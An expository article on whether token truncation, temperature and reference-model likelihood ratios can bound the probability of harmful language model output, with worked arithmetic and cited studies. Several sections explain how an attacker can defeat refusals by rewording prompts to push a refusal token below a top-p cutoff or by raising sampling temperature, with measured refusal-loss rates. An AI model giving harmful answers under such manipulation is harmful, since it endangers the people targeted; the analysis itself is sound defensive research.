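# Likelihood-based filters and penalties as safety guarantees for language model output

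## How a model assigns probability to text, and what a safety guarantee would say

Likelihood-based filters and penalties use the probabilities that language models compute to control what a model produces. Some remove improbable words before the model picks the next one. Others penalise a model during training for moving away from an earlier, trusted version of itself, or reject a finished answer if a trusted model gives it too little probability. The safety case for all of them assumes that harmful text is improbable, at least under a suitable model. A few come with a proof that the probability of a harmful output stays below some bound. The value of such a proof depends on which probability it bounds and what it assumes.

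### From tokens to the probability of a whole answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary V. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. A sampling program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a maximum length L. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a tree in which every node branches into all possible next tokens and every complete answer is a path from the root to a leaf.

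The likelihood of an output is the product of the token probabilities along its path. For a prompt x and an output y made of the tokens y₁ to y_L,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot when the museum is closed. The model gives the token "Every" a probability of 0.2. After "Every" it gives "Monday" 0.5, and after "Every Monday" it gives the end-of-text token 0.8. The likelihood of the complete answer is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08.

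Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually work with surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of a probability. Multiplying probabilities then becomes adding surprisals. Surprisal is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. The museum answer has a surprisal of 1.609 + 0.693 + 0.223, or about 2.53 nats (3.64 bits).

Likelihood shrinks very fast with length. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a likelihood of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, whether it is a recipe for soup or for poison. A tiny likelihood is therefore not a sign of danger by itself. An answer such as "Yes" can also be both very probable and very harmful, so a high likelihood doesn't show that an answer is safe.

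The same string of characters can usually be split into tokens in many ways. Its true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these tokenizations, but people usually score only one. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the missing part and found a gap in log-likelihood of at most 0.5% in most cases, with larger gaps for text full of long, complex words. This gap is negligible for most purposes but matters a little more for a safety bound, because half a percent of a surprisal of 400 nats is 2 nats, or a factor of about seven in probability. The clean solution is to count every tokenization of a harmful text as a separate harmful output.

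### The writing model, the reference model and their ratio

Most confusion about these methods comes from the word "likelihood", because two models are often involved. Let q be the served distribution, meaning the distribution of outputs that a user actually receives after all filtering, reweighting and training. Let p be a reference model, against which a filter or penalty measures the output. (For brevity the prompt drops out of the notation where it stays the same throughout.)

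*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) uses the running example of a health-advice chatbot that is asked for help with tax fraud. Suppose the chatbot's model gives a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰ to both a correct answer about a medicine and a plan for tax fraud, so its likelihoods can't separate the two. A small reference model trained only on medical text might give the medical answer 10⁻²² and the fraud plan 10⁻⁵⁰, which does separate them. But a filter that rejected the fraud plan for its low reference likelihood would also reject a good medical answer that the reference model gives 10⁻⁶⁰ simply because it is long. If the chatbot's model gives that long answer 10⁻⁵⁸, the ratio of the chatbot's likelihood to the reference model's is 100, the same as for the short medical answer, while the ratio for the fraud plan is 10³⁰. Length cancels out of the ratio in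 this example because it lowers both likelihoods by the same factor, though in practice it cancels only partly.

Cutting off unlikely tokens and lowering the temperature, which sharpens the next-token distribution, use only the writing model's own probabilities. If that model gives a harmful continuation high probability, these methods leave it in place. A plain threshold on the probability a trusted model assigns to a text uses the reference likelihood alone. Training penalties for departing from a reference model use the ratio of the two models' likelihoods, averaging its logarithm (the KL divergence). Filters that compare an answer's likelihood under the served model and a safe one use the ratio for each answer separately, as do schemes that accept an answer only if several models could have produced it.

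### What a guarantee has to specify

Let U be the set of unsafe outputs and q(U) its total probability under the served distribution. A safety guarantee is a claim that q(U) is at most some small number ε. That claim means little until several things are settled.

The set U of harmful texts is too large to list, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of length 100. Researchers instead use an oracle, a procedure that labels any given text as harmful or harmless. Nazeri and colleagues allow the oracle to be a blacklist of tokens, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They also require that once a text becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, so an answer that gives dangerous instructions and then retracts them still counts as unsafe. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that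 no algorithm can decide in general whether a piece of code is secure. Their guarantees therefore hold relative to the chosen oracle and don't account for harms it misses.

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) avoid having to specify U by proving a bound that holds for every possible set U at once. But U is still a set of single outputs, and they acknowledge that it excludes harm that arises over several interactions and harm to society at large.

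The second question is whether ε limits the total probability of the forbidden set or only the probability of each output in it. The domain certificate of Emde and colleagues guarantees only that no single forbidden output has a probability above ε. They explain that summing over all forbidden outputs would bound the total, but that the sum is intractable because the set is exponentially large and hard to describe. The same dangerous instructions can be phrased in a great many ways. If a trillion phrasings each had a probability of 10⁻¹², every one would satisfy a certificate of 10⁻¹², but their total probability would be 1.

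A bound may cover one fixed prompt, an average over the prompts that users are likely to send, or every possible prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues compute bounds for one prompt at a time, and by repeating this on a random sample of prompts they obtain a statistical statement about the distribution the sample came from. Emde and colleagues cover all prompts, including adversarial ones. The difference matters a great deal against an attacker. Suppose one prompt in a million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful output and all the others have none. The average risk is one in a billion, but a user who knows the bad prompt and sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful output.

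Finally, the guarantee may hold only with a stated confidence, or only if the reference model is safe. It also applies only to a particular way of sampling. The bounds of Wadhwa and colleagues refer to the model's raw next-token distribution, which means sampling at temperature 1. If a company serves the same model at another temperature, it samples from a different q.

### How small risks add up

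A guarantee per response differs from a guarantee per deployment. Emde and colleagues consider a service that answers 10 requests a second and whose owner can tolerate one bad response a year. The service produces about 315 million responses a year, so the risk per response has to be about 3 in a billion (3.2 × 10⁻⁹, which they round to 10⁻⁹). This service is small compared with ChatGPT, which received about 29,000 messages a second in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a risk of 3 in a billion means about eight failures a day, and one failure a year would require a risk of about 1 in a trillion.

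If each of m responses is unsafe with probability ε, independently of the others, then all of them are safe with probability (1 − ε)^m, and the chance of at least one unsafe response is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. For the service with 315 million responses a year this gives:

| Risk per response (ε) | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 | 1% |
| 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 9.5% |
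| 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 63% |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of failures, mε, closely approximates the chance of at least one failure when it is well below 1. At larger values, it is noticeably higher than that chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output. This produces an average of one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. Being 99% sure of a year without failures requires a per-query risk a hundred times smaller than averaging one failure a year does.

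Some real prompts are riskier than others, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the aggregate risk of n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces the bad behaviour. They observe that much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the largest pᵢ.

The chance of at least one failure across several responses is at most the sum of the individual risks, even if the responses depend on one another. If the bound on each response's risk holds for every prompt, the sum of the bounds also covers a user who adapts each question to the previous answer. If it holds only on average over prompts, such a user can steer towards prompts where failure is more likely, and the chance of a failure can then exceed that sum.

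### Why testing alone does not get there

The most obvious way to show that q(U) is small is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones. Nazeri and colleagues review what this method can show, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact confidence interval for a proportion. When none of n samples is harmful, the upper limit at confidence 1 − α is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). With 10,000 harmless samples, the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 5 in 10,000. Lowering it to 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ would take about 1.7 billion harmless samples for one prompt, which is more than five years of traffic for the service above.

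These rare failures occur in practice. Angell and colleagues put 313 openly harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The two tests differ in decoding method as well as in the number of answers, and the models are small by current standards. An automatic judge labelled the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would produce an average of one false alarm per request. Still, gaps this wide suggest that a few harmless answers to a prompt are weak evidence that the model will not give a harmful one.

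Two other approaches get more out of each query. Jones and colleagues measure the risk of each test prompt and extrapolate the upper tail. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful but can underestimate the risk. Wadhwa and colleagues search the tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unresolved branch, and add up the probability of the finished answers that pass or fail. Their bounds are certain for the given oracle. But any unresolved branch might end in a failing answer, so certifying a risk below 3 in a billion requires leaving less than 3 billionths of the total probability unresolved, which seems infeasible for long, free-form answers.

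### The ratio-cap inequality

The alternative is to inherit safety from another model. Suppose that a number M exists such that, for every output y,

q(y) ≤ M × p(y).

Call M the ratio cap. Adding up both sides over all the outputs in U gives

q(U) = Σ q(y) ≤ M × Σ p(y) = M × p(U).

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) states this bound with M written as 2 to the power k, where k is a number of bits. The unsafe set U consists of outputs substantially similar to some copyrighted work, and the reference model had no access to that work in training. The proof doesn't require listing or even defining U. For any U, the served distribution is at most M times as likely as the reference model to produce an output in U.

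The inequality requires a known cap that holds for every output, including those no one has sampled. A limit on the average log-ratio is weaker, and Vyas and colleagues need an extra assumption and error term to get a similar bound from it. Where the reference model gives an output zero probability, the served distribution must do the same. Caps on single tokens multiply, so if a served model at most doubles the probability of each token, the cap on a 100-token text is about 10³⁰.

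It also needs a reference model for which p(U) is already tiny. With M = 1,000 and a target of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ for q(U), p(U) can be at most 3.2 × 10⁻¹². If p(U) is 1/M or more, the bound on q(U) is at least 1, which is true of any probability. Such a bound is called vacuous. If the reference model is an ordinary safety-trained model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the bound is 10% at M = 1,000 and vacuous at M = 10,000.

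A prompt can make this second condition fail. Vyas and colleagues discuss a user who asks the model to print a protected work and pastes the work into the prompt. Even a model that never saw the work in training will print it with high probability, so p(U) is large and the inequality holds but limits nothing. They consider this acceptable for copyright, since the copying doesn't depend on the training data. It is more of a problem for safety, because a prompt might contain enough of a dangerous text for a trusted model to complete the rest.

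p(U) is no easier to measure than q(U). Confirming a value of 3.2 × 10⁻¹² by sampling would take about 1.7 trillion clean samples, so the evidence that p(U) is small has to come from how the reference model was built. Vyas and colleagues argue that a model without access to a work would reproduce it only by accident, with a probability that typically falls exponentially in the length of the text. Emde and colleagues train their reference model from scratch on text from the permitted domain, so its training data contains no material on the forbidden subjects. Both arguments about training data are plausible, but the bound on q(U) depends on them, and anyone who doubts them has no reason to believe it.

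## Cutting off unlikely tokens: top-k, top-p and min-p

The simplest likelihood filter forbids tokens to which the model itself gives little probability. At every step, a truncation rule chooses a set of allowed tokens and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total, the retained mass Z, so that they add up to 1 again. The sampling program draws the next token from the result. The three best-known rules differ only in how they choose the allowed set:

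- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the kept probabilities add up to a threshold η, often 0.9 or 0.95. (The p in "top-p" and "min-p" has nothing to do with the reference model p.)
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning use the same kind of rule to discard actions that are rare in their data.

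Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The soup needs more", and the most likely next token has a probability of 0.50. With a fraction of 0.05, the min-p cutoff is 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025.

| Token | Model | Top-k (k = 3) | Top-p (η = 0.9) | Min-p (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.538 | 0.515 |
| pepper | 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.215 | 0.206 |
| time | 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
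| garlic | 0.08 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| cream | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.041 |
| love | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gravel | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retained mass Z | 1 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The rules differ more in which tokens they keep when the distribution changes shape. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model assigns a probability of 98.3% to "light" and 1.3% to "sunlight" in a sentence about rainbows. Top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.05 both keep only "light", while top-k with k = 3 also keeps "sunlight" and a token with a probability of 0.1%.

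All three rules rank tokens by probability and keep the top of the list. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that almost every truncation rule in use does this, so for any two of them, one rule's allowed set contains the other's at any given step. No setting of these rules can therefore remove an unsafe token and keep a safe token that ranks below it.

Researchers disagree about which rule produces the best text. Nguyen and colleagues report large gains for min-p at high temperatures, but according to Khanbayov and Kurban, the advantage disappeared when other researchers tuned the competing rules equally thoroughly. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that the three rules scored within a point of one another on school maths problems at temperature 1 and diverged only above temperature 2. All these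 tests measure quality, which is what the rules were designed to improve.

### The unreliable tail

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) to get readable prose from the language model GPT-2. When they searched for the most probable continuation of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they sampled from the full distribution, it wrote nonsense about cattle and lunch. They blamed the nonsense on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that each have little probability but together have too much. If the tail holds 2% of the probability at every step, a text of 200 tokens has a 98% chance of containing at least one tail token, and the model then has to continue from text that contains a mistake.

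Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offer an account of where this tail comes from. The training loss on a word is its surprisal, which is infinite if the model gave the word zero probability, so training pushes the model to put a little probability on everything. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × smoothing distribution,

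where the smoothing distribution is nearly uniform over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1, for example at least 0.8. Truncation then amounts to desmoothing, an attempt to recover the words that the true distribution allows. They illustrate the damage with an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from the previous four. Without smoothing it writes locally coherent text. With smoothing it collapses into gibberish as soon as it draws a word that only the smoothing made possible, because it has no data on what follows.

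If this account is right, top-p cuts far too much. With λ = 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a word that the true distribution rules out gets a probability of about 4 in a million, but top-p at 0.95 can cut a word with a probability of almost 5%. After "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p removes every other next word. Hewitt and colleagues propose a rule that cuts a word only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to how spread out the distribution is. Human judges preferred long documents generated with this rule to those generated with top-p by 53% to 40%.

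They call the mixture an idealised assumption. They also say they don't know which kinds of text truncation rules out over a whole document, and warn that it may stop a model from discussing rare names and topics. Unlikely tokens are therefore not necessarily harmful, since a rare surname can have the same probability as a rare slur.

### What a probability threshold can prove

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, turned the idea of an unreliable tail into a theorem. Let p be the model's next-token distribution and p\* the true one. They assume that the model never underestimates a token by more than a certain factor, so that for some number δ and every token i,

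p(i) ≥ e^(−δ) × p\*(i).

Both distributions add up to 1, so any excess probability on token i must be missing from the other tokens. Each of those can be short by at most a fraction 1 − e^(−δ) of its true probability. Therefore

p(i) − p\*(i) = Σ [p\*(k) − p(k)] ≤ (1 − e^(−δ)) × Σ p\*(k) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ),

where the sums run over all tokens k other than i. If the true probability of token i is zero, the model's probability for it is at most 1 − e^(−δ). A sampler that keeps only tokens above this threshold therefore never draws a token that is impossible under the true distribution.

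The proof is sound, but its assumption is very hard to meet at the thresholds people use. If the model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability, the threshold has to be 0.05. If it gives some tokens only half of their true probability, the threshold has to be 0.5, which leaves at most one token. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a fixed threshold of around 0.0009, which the theorem covers only if the model gives every token at least 99.91% of its true probability. That is hard to believe of any real model, especially for rare words.

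Finlayson and colleagues derive a general limit on underestimation, δ, but it depends on the smallest probability in the model's output. If that probability is 10⁻⁸, the threshold is 1 − 10⁻⁸, which is too high to be useful. In practice, they treat δ as a setting to tune.

They trace part of the model's error to the softmax bottleneck. A language model condenses the context into a list of d numbers, then multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, from which it computes probabilities. In the largest GPT-2, d is 1,600 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the scores can vary in only 1,600 independent directions. The true log-probabilities may vary in many more, which would make some error unavoidable. The bottleneck explains why errors exist and makes it plausible that they are limited, but it doesn't determine the value of δ.

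It also suggests a better filter than a threshold. After "Taylor", GPT-2 gives a probability of 0.0022 to the fragment "Sw", probably because its row in the matrix resembles that of "Swift", and 0.0017 to the surname "Hanson". Any threshold that drops the fragment also drops the surname. Finlayson and colleagues drop only the fragment by testing whether some distribution that gives a token zero probability is compatible with both the matrix and the model's output. If no such distribution exists, the token must be possible, provided that training has minimised the loss.

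Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that top-p's cutoff doesn't fit this framework well. The cutoff depends on the total probability of the kept tokens, so top-p can keep tokens that are individually very improbable. Hewitt and colleagues found that top-p keeps more than ten thousand words after the word "The", so the least probable of them has a probability below 1 in 10,000. The theorem would then require an even more accurate model than it does for a fixed threshold of 0.0009.

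### Possible in human text does not mean safe

Even with a perfect δ, the theorem could rule out gibberish but not harmful text. Finlayson and colleagues take the true distribution to be the one that internet text comes from, so a token has nonzero true probability if somebody on the internet might write it next. If this condition holds at every step, the whole output is text that could occur on the internet, which includes threats, fraud scripts and instructions for making weapons.

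*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) also gives a theoretical argument that a good model will reproduce such text. The paper divides a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, such as "Tell me how to". It assumes that each sensible prompt has a fixed true distribution of answers, that only a tiny share of all texts are possible answers, and that the concept alone determines which ones. A concept counts as harmful if harmful answers make up nearly all of the true distribution, however the query is worded. Training prompts are independent draws from a single distribution, and a share α of them concern harmful concepts.

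Their theorem limits the total variation distance between the pretrained model and the true distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of answers. With high probability over the training sample, the average distance on harmful prompts is at most

(training error + generalisation gap) / α,

and the gap shrinks as the number of training prompts grows. Suppose the training error and the gap add up to 0.01 and one prompt in ten is harmful. The average distance is then at most 0.1. If 95% of the true answers to these prompts are harmful, the model gives harmful answers at least 85% of the time on average. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the bound is 10 and therefore vacuous.

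The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of a harmful concept, which makes harmful answers the norm, so a model that imitates the corpus well has to produce them. On the real internet, a question about poisons may also attract plenty of warnings. Nobody can measure the training error, because nobody can observe the true distribution. Su and colleagues note that what counts as harmful depends on culture and law, and that their framework may not cover multi-turn conversations. Still, to the extent that the corpus contains harmful answers, it seems right that a lower training loss brings the model closer to them.

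This result concerns models before safety training. Su and colleagues assume that safety training makes harmful answers less probable but doesn't eliminate them, and they cite experiments that extracted such answers just by changing the decoding settings. Angell and colleagues drew rare harmful answers from safety-trained models, which fits this assumption. Truncation works best as a safety measure when harmful answers remain only in the tail, because a truncation rule can then remove them completely.

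### What truncation does to a refusal

Suppose a model usually begins its response to a dangerous request with either "Sorry", which starts a refusal, or "Sure", which starts a harmful answer. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.92 and "Sure" 0.05, top-p at 0.9 keeps only "Sorry", and the risk of a harmful opening falls from 5% to zero. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, top-p must keep both tokens to reach 0.9. It then divides their probabilities by their sum, 0.95, which raises the risk from 10% to 10.5%.

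*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proves in general when top-p and min-p leave a single token. Top-p, with any threshold above one half, does so exactly when the top token's probability reaches the threshold. Min-p does so exactly when the runner-up's probability falls below the chosen fraction of the top token's probability. At a fraction of 0.1, min-p removes "Sure" in the first case and keeps it in the second, as top-p does. At 0.05, it keeps "Sure" in both cases, because the cutoff in the first is only 0.046. Top-k keeps "Sure" whenever k is 2 or more.

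So the protection disappears abruptly. An attacker who rewords the request until the probability of "Sorry" drops from 0.92 to 0.89 raises the risk from zero to several percent. Software defaults can also move the cutoff. Chen and Wang note that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, applies top-k before top-p. If the top k tokens hold 97% of the probability, a refusal token with probability 0.88 rises to 0.907 after top-k, and top-p then removes every other token. The same request could therefore be safe in llama.cpp but unsafe in a program that uses top-p alone.

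Truncation can just as easily remove a refusal. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, raises the probability of "Sure" as the first token to 0.92 and lowers that of "Sorry" to 0.05. About one answer in twenty would still begin with a refusal without truncation, but none would with top-p set to 0.9.

The same can happen in the middle of an answer. Suppose a model has started a harmful answer and has a 3% chance of breaking off at the end of each sentence. Over 20 sentences, it has a 46% chance of stopping at some point. If more probable openings for the next sentence total at least 0.9 each time, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 reduces this chance to zero.

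Chen and Wang tested whether truncation can leave a model unable to stop repeating itself, using eleven open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They fed each model the same passage up to 200 times in a row and checked whether it could still write anything else. With top-p at 0.9, the models could only continue the repetition in 71% to 100% of test passages by the last ten repetitions. Without truncation, they always had some chance of writing something else. Chen and Wang didn't test harmful answers, but the same arithmetic applies, because top-p at 0.9 makes any continuation with a probability of 0.9 or more certain.

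### The ratio cap of top-p

Truncation also fits the ratio-cap inequality q(U) ≤ M × p(U), with the untruncated model as the reference model p. At step t, the rule divides the probability of every kept token by the retained mass Z_t. For an output y of L tokens that all survive,

q(y) = p(y) × (1/Z₁) × (1/Z₂) × … × (1/Z_L).

An output with a forbidden token has q(y) = 0. Top-p never stops before the kept probabilities reach η, so every Z_t is at least η and each factor is at most 1/η. This gives

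q(y) ≤ (1/η)^L × p(y).

| Threshold η | Cap for 100 tokens | Cap for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37,600 | 7.6 × 10²² |
| 0.95 | 169 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 152 |

The large numbers come from rescaling at every token. If top-p keeps exactly 90% of the probability at each step, the 100-token texts that survive had a total probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 37,600, before truncation. Top-p rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, so any harmful text among them becomes about 37,600 times as likely.

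This bound is a worst case. Khanbayov and Kurban observe that retained masses usually lie close to 1, and the exact factor for any finished answer can be calculated from numbers the sampling program has already computed. But a guarantee has to cover answers that haven't been generated yet. If the untruncated model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the bound at η = 0.9 and 100 tokens is 3.8, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. At η = 0.99 the bound is about 2.7 in 10,000, so truncation can't make harmful answers much more likely. Because M is never below 1, the inequality can't show that truncation makes the model safer.

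Top-k and min-p have no useful cap on how much they can multiply a token's probability. In a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the k most probable are guaranteed to hold only k/|V| of the probability. With k = 50 and 100,000 tokens, a single step can therefore multiply a probability by up to 2,000. For min-p with a fraction of 0.1, the limit is about 10,000, which occurs when one token is slightly more than ten times as probable as each of the others. Real distributions are rarely so flat, though Holtzman and colleagues note that the scaling factor of top-k varies wildly from step to step.

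A safety test under one rule also gives only a weak guarantee about another. Khanbayov and Kurban run two rules on shared random draws, so that both produce the same text until a draw lands on a token that only one of them allows. The probability that the texts diverge is an upper limit on how much the two rules can differ in the rate of any outcome, including harmful answers. They compared min-p at 0.05 with top-p at 0.95 on school maths problems, using a small Qwen model, and got limits of 0.72 for 256 tokens and 0.945 for 1,024. If the 1,024-token limit were similar for dangerous requests, a company that measured 0.1% harmful answers under one rule could conclude only that the rate under the other is below 95%. The true difference is probably much smaller, as it was for accuracy in their experiments, but the company would have to measure it.

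### Harm made of likely tokens

Truncation works best when a single token carries the whole danger, as in the refusal example, but harm is often spread over ordinary words. Suppose a medical chatbot writes "You can stop taking these tablets" and gives "after" a probability of 0.60 and "without" 0.35, followed in either case by "asking your doctor". Top-p at 0.9 keeps both words, as do min-p at its usual settings and top-k with k of 2 or more. Both words are common in fluent sentences, and their probabilities alone give no grounds for dropping either.

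*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) cites a finding that low-probability tokens tend to accompany epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. This helps explain why truncation improves coherence. But if a model has seen a dangerous procedure described hundreds of times, its own description will contain few improbable tokens.

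The problem gets worse as the answer grows, because once the context contains the first half of a harmful answer, the second half is the natural continuation. For example, a harmful answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6 given the ones before it, has a likelihood of only 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Yet each token is the most probable at its step, since no other can have a probability above 0.4. Top-k, top-p and min-p always keep the most probable token, so they cannot block this answer at any setting, and at their strictest settings it is the only answer the model can give.

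## Temperature, and how decoding settings change the rate of unsafe answers

Temperature changes the probabilities of tokens without removing any of them. A sampling program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

q(i) = p(i)^(1/τ) / Σ p(j)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 the distribution is unchanged. Higher temperatures make it flatter, and lower ones make it sharper. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1. Programs treat a temperature of exactly 0 as greedy decoding, which always picks that token.

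When a model has only two possible answers, one safe and one unsafe, the formula raises the odds between them to the power 1/τ. An unsafe answer with a probability of 1% at τ = 1 has odds of 1 to 99. Lowering τ to 0.5 squares those odds to 1 to 9,801, a probability of about 0.01%. Raising τ to 2 takes their square root, about 1 to 10, which is a probability of 9.1%.

| Unsafe answer at τ = 1 | Greedy | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 |
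|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 0.000001% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 60% | 100% | 69% | 55% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 75% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. If the model rarely gives an unsafe answer, a low temperature nearly eliminates it, but if the model usually gives that answer, it becomes even more frequent. Lowering the temperature for safety therefore works only when the most likely answer is safe, and jailbreaks are designed to make an unsafe answer the most likely one.

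Raising the temperature above 1 multiplies the smallest risks by the largest factors. In the two-answer case, τ = 2 turns a small probability ε into roughly √ε. The service with 315 million responses a year needed a risk of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ per response to average one failure a year. A model that meets this target at τ = 1 would have a risk of about 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ at τ = 2, or 18,000 failures a year. The factor grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no fixed ratio cap M covers temperatures above 1. At temperatures below 1, the most likely token's probability grows by the largest factor. Its new probability can't exceed 1, so no token's probability can grow by a factor of more than 1 divided by the most likely token's original probability. As with truncation, these per-token caps multiply over the length of an answer.

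### One temperature per token or per answer

The formula can also apply to whole answers, with p(i) as the likelihood of a complete text. Sampling programs apply it to one token at a time, because applying it to whole answers would require a sum over every possible text. The same change in temperature can raise the risk of an unsafe answer under one version and lower it under the other.

Suppose a model begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.6 and then gives one of ten equally likely explanations. Otherwise it begins with "Sure" and always continues with the same harmful answer. The risk at τ = 1 is 40%. Setting τ = 0.5 squares the probabilities and renormalizes them. If this is done per token, the risk falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 31%, and the later tokens don't change it. Applying τ = 0.5 to whole answers instead raises the risk to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.036), or 82%, because each of the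 ten refusals has a probability of only 0.06 and their squares sum to 0.036.

Per-token temperature rescales the probabilities after every prefix, regardless of how finely the probability is divided among later continuations. Whole-answer temperature favours the single most likely text, even if that text is unsafe and most of the probability belongs to safe answers, or the reverse. A theorem about one version therefore does not apply to the other.

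Refusals have an advantage under both versions if their wording varies little, and it seems to vary very little. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that when the small model Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful requests under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I".

Temperature also interacts with truncation. In the earlier refusal example, top-p at 0.9 kept only "Sorry" because its probability was 0.92. Suppose the other possible openings are "Sure" with 0.05 and "However" with 0.03. If the program first applies τ = 1.5, the probability of "Sorry" falls to 0.80, so top-p also keeps "Sure". After renormalization, "Sure" has a probability of 12.5%, so a modest change in temperature has removed the protection that top-p provided. Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because temperature doesn't change their ranking.

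### Refusals at high temperature

The best-known early demonstration is *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, by Huang and colleagues (2023). Howard and colleagues summarise it as showing that just varying decoding settings such as temperature substantially raised the rate of harmful answers from safety-trained open models. An attacker didn't need a clever prompt or any change to the weights.

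Howard and colleagues measured the effect on seven newer open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They collected each model's greedy answers to 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. For the prompts a model refused, they then drew ten answers at each of several temperatures and had three classifiers vote on whether they were still refusals.

At τ = 2, an average of 91.9% of the sampled answers were. The figures ranged from 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one set of prompts, to 97.9%, for Gemma-4-12B on another. The decline is uneven. For Llama-3.1-8B on the largest set, the share fell from 98.5% at τ = 1 to 97.5% at τ = 1.5 and 92.1% at τ = 2. Across the seven models, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers.

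These numbers overstate the danger somewhat. The shares of preserved refusals count garbled text as a lost refusal, and some of the refused prompts were harmless, so answering them was an improvement. Among prompts whose greedy answer was neither harmful nor a refusal, 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at τ = 2 were harmful. Howard and colleagues call this a low risk. It is low for a set of prompts that includes many dangerous requests, but it is more than two million times the target of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, and dangerous requests would have to be extremely rare in ordinary traffic to make up the difference.

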